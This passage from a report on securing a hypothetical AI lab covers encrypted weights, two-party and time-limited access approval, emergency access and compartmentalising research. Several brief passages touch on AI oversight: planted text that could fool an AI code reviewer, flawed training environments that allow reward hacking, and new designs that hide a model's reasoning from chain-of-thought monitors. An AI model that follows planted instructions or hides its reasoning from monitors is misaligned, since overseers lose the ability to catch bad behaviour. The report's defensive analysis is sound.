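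They also tested a much more extreme restriction, in which a strong model gives a weaker one only ten yes-or-no answers. On harder tests, the weaker model then solved 7 to 38 percent of the problems that it had got wrong and the stronger one had got right. Some of that gain came from the weaker model rechecking its own work. The restriction might suit a dangerous model that serves customers, but it is useless to a researcher who needs to see exactly what the strong model writes.

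### Confidential computing

None of this stops administrators from reading the weights in a machine's memory. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside protected hardware, called a trusted execution environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and the AI developer, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describe how it works:

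1. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form.
2. When a machine starts, a security chip measures each piece of software it loads and combines the measurements into a short fingerprint.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint. This signed statement is an attestation.
4. A keyserver compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs and releases the decryption key only if it matches.
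5. The program decrypts the weights inside protected memory, which the operating system can't read.

At the invented lab, this would close the direct routes to the weights for the 25 cluster administrators and the 18 people in storage and backup, as long as no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere. But anyone who can approve a program or change the keyserver's list can approve one that prints the weights, so the lab has to add both groups to its graph of effective access. It also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A flaw in the approved program would still expose the weights.

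Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that, for SL4 and SL5, RAND expects the protected hardware to resist physical attack and run only code that auditors have checked and signed. They add that developers of dangerous models may want to block their own staff's access to the weights from the start of pretraining.

Requiring signed code is awkward for researchers who write new code every hour. In the design Anthropic was exploring in 2025, a small trusted loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed. An interpretability team could avoid a review for each experiment if the lab approved one program that runs intervention graphs and enforces the output cap. Debugging is still hard because protected hardware deliberately disables the tools for inspecting a running program.

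Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran into this problem in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The GPU profiler switched off automatically, and fine-grained timers sometimes gave negative results. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine and reported both good and bad results. Well-configured inference lost 1 to 3 percent of its speed, while poorly configured software lost 30 to 40 percent. Training on eight GPUs took 11 to 13 percent longer in the main tests and 24 percent longer with a more compact number format, because the GPUs had to encrypt everything they sent one another.

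If a 13 percent increase held, a 30-day frontier run would take 34 days. The increase may well be larger on a large cluster, because NVIDIA's confidential mode on these machines blocks RDMA, the direct transfers between a network adapter and GPU memory that large training jobs rely on. Data has to pass through the processors at each end instead, over an encrypted channel that carried about 10 GB per second, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit adapter can handle. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across several machines. They expect a new standard, TDISP, to allow protected direct transfers once hardware and drivers support it.

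OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for this technology and described it as "still nascent". It has since become a commercial product for inference. Cohere, a model developer, sells a service that protects both the CPU and the GPU, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a rack of 72 GPUs. A talk at CC Summit in June 2026 presented attesting all the chips in such a rack as a challenge, and a frontier training run uses many racks.

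The mix of chips is another obstacle. Jang writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs don't yet support confidential computing, and that Anthropic trains on TPUs and Amazon's chips as well as NVIDIA's. No frontier developer appears to have publicly described a full training run inside attested hardware. The invented lab could start by moving its inference and interpretability services, which fit on a few machines, to attested hardware, and keep protecting the training run with the frontier segment and its egress limit.

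## Granting, approving and withdrawing access

Researchers at the invented lab can do most of their work with frontier checkpoints through remote interfaces, but occasionally one of them has to access the weights directly. Nobody has standing permission to do that, so the lab needs a way to grant access for a few days and then withdraw it.

### One request

Suppose the error on a frontier training run jumps on day 19. Mira, who holds the interpretability and reinforcement learning roles, suspects some weights in one layer have grown far too large. She can't check because her usual interface blocks requests for weights. She wants to compare the last checkpoint before the jump with the first one after it, which should take three days.

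A researcher requesting access to model weights names the run, the two checkpoints and the layer she needs, and explains why the interface isn't enough. An approver who has never met her can then look up the run and confirm that the error jumped. If she gave her reason as "debugging", the approver could only guess whether to believe her.

The requester needs only two checkpoints, so she asks for a role that opens only named checkpoints, in a remote session that runs inside the frontier segment and can't send files out. The reader role on the checkpoint store, which she considered first, would give her access to 456 checkpoints by day 19, with hourly saves and no deletions.

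The request software picks an approver who is on duty and works in another team. The approver checks the run, reads what the role allows, and approves the request with a hardware key 35 minutes after Mira submits it. Mira will work about eight hours on each of the three days, so the grant covers three eight-hour windows, giving her 24 hours of live access instead of 72. She opens each window with her own key.

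The log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requester | Mira, hardware key, company laptop |
| Reason | Error jump on day 19; compare one layer before and after |
| Role first chosen | Reader on the checkpoint store |
| Role granted | Remote session, two named checkpoints |
| Approver | On-duty approver from another team, Tuesday 10:40 |
| Valid | Three eight-hour windows, Tuesday to Thursday |
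| Ended | Thursday 12:20, by Mira |

Neither Mira, nor her approver, nor the access administrators should be able to alter this log.

Removing Mira from the role stops new logins, but a session she has already opened may carry on, and a temporary cloud credential often works until it expires. One remedy, described in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, is to make privileged cloud identities log in again every hour. Jobs are harder to end cleanly, because one that Mira submits on Thursday morning could keep reading the checkpoints under a service account for another two weeks. When the grant ends, the lab has to close her session, stop her jobs or get fresh approval for them, and delete her working directory so that it doesn't leave another forgotten copy behind.

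### OpenAI's AccessManager

The AccessManager service that OpenAI described in June 2024 handled requests much like Mira's. Each resource had a policy, which could be strict or flexible, for who could approve access. Access to storage that held model weights needed approval from more than one person. Grants for sensitive resources expired after a set period unless the holder renewed them.

OpenAI had also connected GPT-4 to the service. An employee could search for a resource, and the model would suggest roles that granted access to it. OpenAI wanted to steer people away from broad, generic roles, which they tend to request because those are the ones they have heard of. Because the model could suggest the wrong role, the employee had to decide whether to request it, and where the policy required several approvers, they also had to approve the request. OpenAI gave no figures for how often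 the suggestions were right or how often employees followed them.

That description is now two and a half years old, and OpenAI's later statements are briefer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had reduced standing privileges as part of tighter controls that brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Multi-party approval for weights evidently remained a policy, but neither document names AccessManager, so outsiders can't tell whether it is still in use.

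### Standing and just-in-time access

Mira's grant is an example of just-in-time access, which a person requests when they need it and loses after a limited period. The alternative is standing access, which a person holds all the time. Sixty people at the lab have standing access to the frontier checkpoint because they can start jobs under a service account that reads it. Over a 168-hour week, they hold 60 × 168 = 10,080 person-hours of access. If each of them instead gets three four-hour grants a week, the total is 60 × 3 × 4 = 720 person-hours, or 93 percent less.

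Someone who steals one of those accounts and tries it at a random moment now has about a 7 percent chance of finding that it has access. Monitoring also gets easier, because if only Mira holds a grant on Wednesday afternoon, the security team knows that anyone else reading the weights is unauthorized.

The 93 percent figure overstates the protection against a patient attacker. Someone who has taken over an engineer's laptop can wait for the engineer's next grant. With three evenly spaced grants a week, the average wait is about a day. Each grant lasts four hours, which is long enough to copy the checkpoint over a fast line, so the egress limit has to stop that theft.

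Automatic approval can undo almost all of the benefit. If software grants every request from the sixty within seconds, a thief who steals one of their accounts can request access and get it. The lab is then almost as exposed as before, although it has a better log.

Having people approve every request takes a lot of time, though. Sixty people with three grants each make 180 requests a week, which take 15 hours to review at five minutes each. Most of the sixty only want to run approved jobs, so the lab can have them submit those jobs through a launcher that never gives them the service account's credential. The launcher can issue each job a credential that expires when the job ends. This also works for service accounts, which can't use an approval process that requires an explanation. Requests like Mira's are then rare enough for someone to read properly.

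Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has been reducing the number of human and software accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. This was part of a hardening effort that began in April and took priority over research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had met the criteria for returning to their old jobs by early summer. It didn't publish the number of accounts with standing access before or after the reduction.

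### Two-party control

The need for an approver in Mira's case is an example of two-party control, the rule that a second authorized person must agree to a sensitive action. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) argued for using it throughout AI development, and noted that large technology companies already relied on it against advanced attackers and insiders. In Anthropic's version, nobody has persistent access to critical production systems. Employees instead ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic thought that even young AI labs without large budgets could do this.

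The 2023 proposal covered every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Requiring approval for every action on those systems would overwhelm the approvers. It would be more manageable to require approval only for actions by which one person acting alone could do harm that the lab can't reverse. These include reading or copying frontier weights, raising the egress limit and deleting logs. Changes to roles and approval rules should also require approval, because otherwise an access administrator could let in an unauthorized person without anyone else noticing.

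The person who approves an access request must understand it well enough to refuse it, and must be free to refuse. Subordinates often aren't free to refuse. If a research director asks a junior member of the team to approve something, the junior will probably assume that the director has a good reason. The lab should therefore exclude anyone who reports to the requester, directly or through other managers. Under this rule, nobody in the company can approve a request from the CEO. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the CEO. The easiest way to do that is to give the CEO no access to the weights, since a CEO hardly needs it.

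Personnel records don't list friendships, so it is hard to prevent a requester's friends from approving her request. If she can choose her approver from a pool of twelve, she needs only one accomplice in the pool to gain improper access. If the software chooses at random, the accomplice has a one-in-twelve chance of being selected. She could still cancel and resubmit the request until the software selects the accomplice, so a repeated request should go back to the first approver.

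An administrator who can reset passwords and register new hardware keys could log in as an approver and confirm their own access request. Registering an approver's key should therefore require two people.

Approvers also get used to saying yes. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, an approver handling 15 a week would see one about every 13 years. Anthropic has seen this habit form with its coding tool, Claude Code, which usually shows employees unfamiliar commands before running them. Anthropic judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost none of the commands are malicious. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically. People approve far more commands than requests for weights, and presumably with less thought, so this is only indirect evidence about weight access.

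In a second example, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some flawed training environments (the tasks and scoring programs used in reinforcement learning), but human reviewers whose job was to look for faults dismissed the flags as false positives. Some of those environments stayed in training longer than they should have, and the company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The lab could similarly require approvers to record what they checked, and occasionally send them a fake request they should refuse.

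By 2025 Anthropic used two-party control for access to model weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), any employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The company also planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some evidently existed at the time.

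Anthropic's ASL-3 standard puts "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, a category that includes anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. Being able to fill in the form would be enough for Mira to qualify. Anthropic emphasizes that two-party control makes one compromised account less likely to expose the weights. It probably also deters some insiders, since they have to lie to a colleague and leave a record, but the company doesn't claim that its standard stops people who are entitled to request access.

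### Enforcing approval through code

An approval rule works best when the system can't proceed without it. For the training code that runs under the frontier service account, the lab can enforce a second person's approval in four steps:

1. An engineer signs a proposed change with a personal cryptographic key.
2. The code-hosting software blocks the change until someone else, from the team that owns that part of the code, approves it. Any later edit cancels the approval.
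3. A build system turns the approved code into a program and signs the program.
4. The frontier cluster runs only programs with that signature.

An engineer who copies an unapproved program straight onto a machine cannot run it. The weak points are the code-hosting software's settings and the build system's signing key, so changing either should also require two people.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described parts of this arrangement. In 2024, OpenAI required approval from more than one person to merge code into the branch from which it deployed its research infrastructure. It also kept the configuration of that infrastructure in code, and automated checks enforced the configuration on every change, usually several times a day. An administrator who added a permission by hand would presumably have lost it at the next check. In 2025, Anthropic began requiring changes to be signed, added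 extra reviews for some changes, and made named teams responsible for critical parts of the code.

If the lab keeps its access grants in code as well, every change to a role goes through the same review. The lab can then add an automatic test that rejects any change giving a person standing read access to frontier checkpoints. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes similar tests for networks, such as a check that two machines barred from exchanging traffic still can't do so.

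Anthropic also uses Claude as a reviewer. In 2025, Claude helped review routine changes, particularly to less sensitive files, and small updates to changes that people had already approved. By February 2026, a model was also checking whether the stated purpose of a change matched its actual effects. This is useful because tired human reviewers tend to read the description and skim the code. The invented lab should still require a human approver for frontier training code, since a model may be fooled by text an attacker has planted in the change.

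According to the same report, however, people at Anthropic review the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. The invented lab accepts a similar gap in review for its small experiments.

### When a run fails at night

Suppose a frontier training run stops at 3 a.m. and the on-call engineer can't find anyone to approve access. If the run uses 50 machines with eight GPUs each, at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, waiting six hours for the office to open would waste $7,200. On a run with 100,000 GPUs, the same wait would cost $1.8 million, and the engineer would be under heavy pressure to get around the approval rule.

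Most of this pressure is avoidable. When a machine breaks, the engineer can, without reading the weights, remove it from the run and tell the launcher to restart from the last checkpoint. For the rarer failures that require opening a file, the lab can keep an approver on call, ideally someone in a time zone where it is daytime.

If that fails too, emergency access, often called "break glass" access, lets one engineer open a restricted resource alone. The lab can limit the danger by restricting the grant to an hour, recording the session and alerting the security team immediately. The engineer gets the same narrow role as Mira, and the egress limit stays on. Someone from another team reviews the session the next working day. This is much safer than the permanent emergency access that worried RAND.

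The lab also has to decide what happens if nobody answers the alert. When OpenAI's system for monitoring AI models detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. By the same logic, the lab's emergency access could close after 30 minutes unless a second person has confirmed it. An engineer making an honest repair might be interrupted after half an hour, but the same limit would apply to an attacker who crashed the run to trigger emergency access.

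Ordinary emergency access depends on both the request system and the user directory, so the lab needs a separate way to log in if either fails. It can store two hardware keys in separate safes, with a different person in charge of each, and require both keys to log in. It should test the keys twice a year, since keys left unused for three years may no longer work.

### Joining, moving and leaving

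Granting access to new employees is easy because the personnel record gives their team and function, which determine their roles. On their first day, researchers at the lab can run experiments on small models. Roles that give access to frontier checkpoints can wait until the researchers have finished vetting and need those roles for their work.

Transfers cause more trouble. The new manager will ask for the access a new team member needs, but nobody has much reason to ask for the old access to be removed. Someone who changes teams once a year and never loses a role will have four teams' access after three years. The data engineer in the opening example kept a path to the weights this way.

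When someone changes teams, the lab can automatically remove their old roles on the transfer date. People often need to finish work for their former team, so they can request the old role for another two weeks. The lab needs to search separately for access granted directly to the person rather than through a role, because changing the team field won't remove it.

When someone leaves, the lab must disable their main account and also remove them from the frontier segment's directory, end their open sessions, cancel their personal access keys, replace any shared passwords they knew, and find new owners for their scheduled jobs and service accounts. If they approved access requests, the lab must assign that task to someone else.

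Some companies cut sensitive access as soon as an employee resigns. This is sensible, but it would have done little to stop Linwei Ding, who was uploading Google's files long before he resigned. After a resignation, the security team should also review the person's past file transfers and access grants while the person is still there to answer questions.

### Measuring the friction

Slow or confusing requests cost research time and encourage people to avoid the system. Suppose that, with most routine jobs going through the launcher, the lab handles 120 access requests in a month:

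| Measure | Result | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 12 minutes | Too few approvers, if it rises |
| Requests left overnight | 20 | No approver on duty |
| Refusals | 3 | Careless approval or unclear rules |
| Emergency uses | 6 | The normal route is too slow |
| First choice of role too broad | 30 | A narrower role is missing or hard to find |

The median wait is short, but most of the total waiting time comes from the slowest requests. If 100 requests take 12 minutes on average and the other 20 take 14 hours, the first group adds up to 20 hours of waiting and the second to 280. Adding an approver on the evening shift would reduce the total far more than cutting five minutes from each daytime request.

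If approvers refuse only a few requests, the requests may have been good, or the approvers may not have read them. The time taken to approve each request helps show which, because nobody can check a training run in four seconds. The number of refusals should never be a target, since approvers could meet it by refusing legitimate requests.

The lab should read the reason for each emergency use. If four of the six happened on Sunday afternoons because no approver was working, the lab has a staffing problem. The requests for over-broad roles may also share a cause. If 22 of the 30 people first asked for the reader role because they wanted to inspect a single checkpoint, the lab should list the narrower role first, or create it if it doesn't exist.

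These figures leave out researchers who have stopped requesting access. A researcher who once waited 14 hours may keep a private copy of the next checkpoint or borrow a colleague's login, which will make the month's figures look better. If requests fall while the lab finds more stray copies in its inventory, it should ask its researchers what they are doing instead of requesting access.

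## Limiting what research teams know of each other's work

Approvals and egress limits protect files, but much of what an AI developer wants to keep secret is also in conversations, slides and people's memories. For example, the log of Mira's three days with the checkpoints records every window she opened, but not what a colleague in pretraining told her over lunch about how the run works.

Developers can protect this knowledge by dividing it into compartments, each open only to a listed group of people. A compartment covers the code, documents, chat channels and meetings on one subject, and the people on its list agree not to discuss the subject with anyone else. A compartment is narrower than a role. All the invented lab's reinforcement learning staff hold the same role, but the list for a new training method might name only eight of them.

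### Why insights need compartments more than weights do

A lab can keep its weights on a few servers and off laptops, but algorithmic insights end up on laptops because researchers have to write them down, turn them into code and argue about them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore call compartments the central organizing principle for protecting insights. Compartments limit how much can leak through any one person or laptop.

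Suppose the invented lab sorts its most valuable methods into six subjects. Without compartments, each of its 400 technical staff can read about all six, for a total of 2,400 person-subject pairings. If the lab limits each subject to a list of 40 people, the total falls to 240. A thief who takes over a random employee's account can then read about 0.6 subjects on average instead of six. However, a research director on all six lists could still expose all six subjects.

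Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organization to decide where to draw the boundaries. They suggest, for example, separating new model designs from methods of processing training data, or current capabilities from future research plans. A lab could also separate methods that improve AI in general from those specific to a dangerous capability. Since weights can reveal part of the method behind them, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a developer to protect the weights adequately before adding measures to protect insights.

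Limits on who can see restricted research have to apply to the company's software as well as its people. Security staff at frontier developers told researchers that an internal coding assistant with broad access to the code might show restricted work to someone who isn't allowed to see it. The lab should make such tools search only what the person using them has permission to see.

### How RAND studied the problem

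The study relies mainly on expert judgment. RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten experts attended, and ten more contributed separately. Participants marked on worksheets which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defences would work. The researchers converted the yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and looked for attacks that scored higher than the defences against them. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for real cases.

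The result is a list of 44 attack vectors, or ways to steal an insight. Thirty-eight come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The other six matter mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking about it or showing it. They include coaxing information from a researcher in conversation, learning from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Participants ranked human intelligence (using people as sources) as the most serious category. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or trick current ones.

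Four participants were security engineers and four led security teams, while others specialized in espionage or hardware. Only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The panel was well qualified to judge how thieves work, but much less qualified to judge how secrecy affects research. RAND later sought comments from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and this may have helped. The study also concentrates on theft and considers tampering or lost availability only where they affect secrecy, so it largely excludes errors that compartments hide from other teams.

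### One question at six degrees of secrecy

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the security levels for weights. A developer can choose different levels for its weights and its insights, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

ISL1 has no compartments, only ordinary security such as two-factor login. At ISL2, managers customarily share sensitive research only with teams that need it, but software doesn't enforce this. ISL3 has formal compartments, each with a codeword, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement. The login system keeps non-members out, and monitoring records what passes between compartments.

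At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys. The operating system tags any file made from a restricted one, so a copy or excerpt keeps the original's restrictions. At ISL5, people in the most sensitive compartments work in only one compartment and sometimes must wait before moving to another. The compartments have separate buildings and suppliers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with Dr. Chen, who helps choose training data at a hypothetical AI company. Another team has found a recipe that trains a model to a given standard with much less computing power. Dr. Chen needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of data, because her team is deciding which data to collect next.

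| Level | What Dr. Chen receives | What an attacker with her account gets |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | The full recipe, pasted into a chat channel that dozens of people can see | The recipe, which any of those dozens of accounts would also give |
| ISL1 | The full recipe, from the other team's repository | The recipe and every other team's methods |
| ISL2 | A summary, which her manager requests from the other team's lead | Her own team's work and the summary |
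| ISL3 | A summary with the techniques removed, sent through a logged channel | The same, but requests to many compartments raise an alarm |
| ISL4 | The same summary, with two approvals and a hidden marker unique to her copy | The same, and a leaked copy can be traced to her |
| ISL5 | The same summary, on a storage device that two people hand over after a security officer's review | The same, with no network connection to the other compartment |

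The biggest change in what Dr. Chen receives comes between ISL1 and ISL2, when a summary replaces the recipe. This step is also inexpensive because it needs no new technology, only managers who are willing to refuse requests for the recipe. After that, she gets much the same information at every level, but with more delay. The higher levels protect the recipe from an attacker who compromises more than her account. At ISL4, for example, an attacker who controlled every server her team uses still couldn't decrypt the other team's files.

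The example makes secrecy look easier than it is because Dr. Chen knows exactly what to ask. If the recipe depended on a kind of data that she was about to discard, she would have no reason to ask about it, and the other team might not know about her plan. A summary can also be wrong, and she can't check it against the original.

The hypothetical lab could apply ISL2 to all its research and reserve ISL3 for perhaps six subjects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a lab could adopt ISL3 and still resemble an ordinary company, although staff will notice the constraints. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how the company operates by limiting travel and remote work, and some staff might have to live on site.

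### The dispute over cost

The experts generally agreed that insights need to be compartmentalized and that strict compartments harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. They disagreed about whether the protection justifies that harm in a particular organization. Views on physical measures differed by profession. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that soundproofed or shielded rooms were necessary, while people from the intelligence services mostly thought them essential for defending against states. The study takes no side and has no measurement of lost research that could settle the matter.

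Duplicated work is the easier cost to estimate. A compartment hides failed experiments along with successful ones, so other teams may repeat the failures. If a team at the invented lab spends a week on 500 GPUs testing an idea that fails, the experiment costs $252,000 at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. If other teams unknowingly repeat ten such experiments a year, the lab wastes about $2.5 million, plus the researchers' time. It could avoid much of this by letting one or two senior people see every team's list of experiments and warn a team before it repeats one. Those people would then be on every access list, like the research director.

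The harm from missed errors is harder to measure. In a well-known example from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, managers didn't tell most staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, what the uranium was for. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that Emilio Segrè, a colleague from the Los Alamos laboratory, visited the plant and found a risk that purified uranium stored there would start a chain reaction. The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant would never hold that much, but it didn't know that a much smaller amount is dangerous in water. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the physics, and the plant changed its plans.

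Leslie Groves, the general in charge, argued that compartments improved efficiency as well as secrecy, because they kept people working on their own jobs. Scientists at Los Alamos were allowed to talk much more freely among themselves. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

An AI developer can't use either episode to estimate how many errors or thefts to expect. But Oak Ridge had a problem that Dr. Chen's example leaves out. The staff there couldn't ask Los Alamos for a summary of the danger because they didn't know the danger existed. They learned of it only because a visitor who knew the physics was allowed to look around.

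### OpenAI's restricted projects

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun restricting its own staff in this way. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* relays that the changes also included stricter vetting and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January. The information came from several people close to the company. OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular breach.

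OpenAI staff called this practice "information tenting." According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, employees could work only on projects for which they had specific clearance. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the system walled off even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

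This is the most direct public evidence of how compartments hinder work at a frontier developer, but it doesn't include the number of projects or people affected or an estimate of the delay. The tents may also have restricted conversation more effectively than access to code, if Reuters was right that anyone with access to OpenAI's shared repository could see details of many projects. A company in that position has most of the inconvenience of compartments but only part of the protection.

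### Why safety research is the hard case

Most researchers need only a summary of other teams' work, but safety researchers often need more detail because they look for ways one team's change undermines a protection another team relies on.

Limiting what teams know of each other's work can weaken monitoring, for example. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour. A new design might let a model do more of its reasoning internally and write less of it down. The design team would see a more capable model, but the monitoring team, outside the compartment, might learn of the change only when its monitor started missing bad behaviour. New designs are also among a developer's most valuable secrets, so the company has a strong reason to hide what the monitoring team needs to know.

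These controls can hinder safety researchers. At ISL3, a person who requests material from many compartments raises an alarm because a spy collecting secrets would do the same. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count this as a benefit, but safety researchers may make such requests every week. At ISL4, the company also compares building-entry logs, travel, unusual meetings and communications to find insiders who may be a risk, and it reviews what staff publish. A researcher preparing to criticize a project might reasonably worry about looking like a risk.

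The study includes whistleblower protection, starting at ISL2. As described, the protection covers staff who report security concerns, including abuses by insiders. Staff worried that a model is unsafe, or that the company is testing it carelessly, would need a broader rule.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows what can happen when the rules are unclear or when the company and its staff understand them differently. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree not to develop models whose reasoning nobody can monitor.

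The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest account. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff suspected that the three researchers had given secrets about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help with its own investigation. They asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI fired all three.

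OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information." In its full statement, which Financial Express reprinted, the company says the investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI denies that the decision was related to raising safety concerns, and says it forgives mistakes made in good faith. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the firings.

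The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and they told the newspaper that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. They say Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had authorized him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt.

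Wang's case concerns access control directly. She said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to Korbak and colleagues, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. She asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so, and her mail program mixed the executive's messages with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves unclear what it did object to. If Wang's account is right, IT could have prevented the incident by acting on her request, which she says she first made nearly a year earlier.

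Outsiders can't tell who is right about the alleged breaches. OpenAI's statement gives no example of anything the researchers disclosed, and the three have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. Korbak calls the disappearing-message setting a basic security practice, and it does protect a conversation from someone who later steals the phone. But it also deletes the record that could show whether a conversation was harmless, which makes it harder for either side to prove its case. RAND's benchmark bans unmanaged messaging apps for sensitive insights as early as ISL2, so a developer could have good reasons for such a rule even if nobody had leaked anything.

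Even if the firings were fair, they could discourage safety work. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. This comes from one party to the dispute and nobody has measured it, but it is plausible. Staff who don't know which act got a colleague fired will tend to avoid anything similar, including things the company permits. In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired two researchers from its Superalignment safety team for allegedly leaking information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

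On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it hasn't done so. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, argues that these agreements provide far less than the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

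### Rules that let safety staff see across compartments

The invented lab can avoid much of this conflict by deciding what safety staff may see before it creates a compartment. It should not open one until the compartment's access list includes at least two safety researchers who don't report to the project's leader. Those researchers can then find problems that nobody outside the compartment would know to ask about, as Segrè did at Oak Ridge.

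If the lab assigns two different safety researchers to each of its six compartments, each of the twelve sees only one subject, and none can spot a problem that arises between two subjects. The lab therefore also needs a small group, perhaps three people, on all six lists. Together, the two groups add 12 + 18 = 30 pairings to the earlier 240. The total of 270 is still about a ninth of the original 2,400.

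The three people who see everything will be obvious targets for a spy. They should read restricted material only on locked-down machines that don't allow copying, and the lab should vet them as carefully as it vets its access administrators. The security team must also know their job, so that it doesn't treat every question they ask as a sign of theft. The lab should still log their access, since one of them could be a thief.

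Seeing a problem is of little use if the researcher can't tell the people it affects. The lab can let safety staff send warnings out of a compartment that describe the consequence without the method. For example, "The next model will write down much less of its reasoning" is enough for the monitoring team to start work without revealing how the new design operates. If the project's leader thinks even that reveals too much, someone outside the project should decide within a few days whether to send the warning.

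Contact with outside groups needs its own written rule, which the three researchers also asked for. It should name the groups, the subjects staff may discuss with them, the approved channels and the person who can allow an exception. Anthropic has taken a step toward this by telling staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, one of which is model architectures. Such a list is clear, but it would rule out the conversation Balesni wanted to have about which designs companies should agree not to build. In such a case, an approver at the lab could read the document, remove any secrets and sign the version that may leave. Both the researcher and the company would then have a record of what the company allowed. An encrypted channel managed by the lab could protect the conversation from thieves while preserving it.

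Finally, the lab needs a protected route for raising safety concerns as well as security concerns. The rules should let staff take restricted details to a named person outside both research management and the security team, such as a board member cleared for every compartment. That person also needs the power to delay a test or a release. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Constantin reports that the executives said the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

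A protected route shouldn't excuse someone who sends secrets to a competitor and calls it a safety concern. The lab can still investigate leaks and dismiss people for them. Someone whose project the accused person hasn't criticized should make the decision, and the lab should tell that person in writing what they did and which rule they broke. It can then tell other staff which rule was involved, without naming anyone, so that they don't have to guess what is forbidden.

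## Access for AI agents, contractors and outside evaluators

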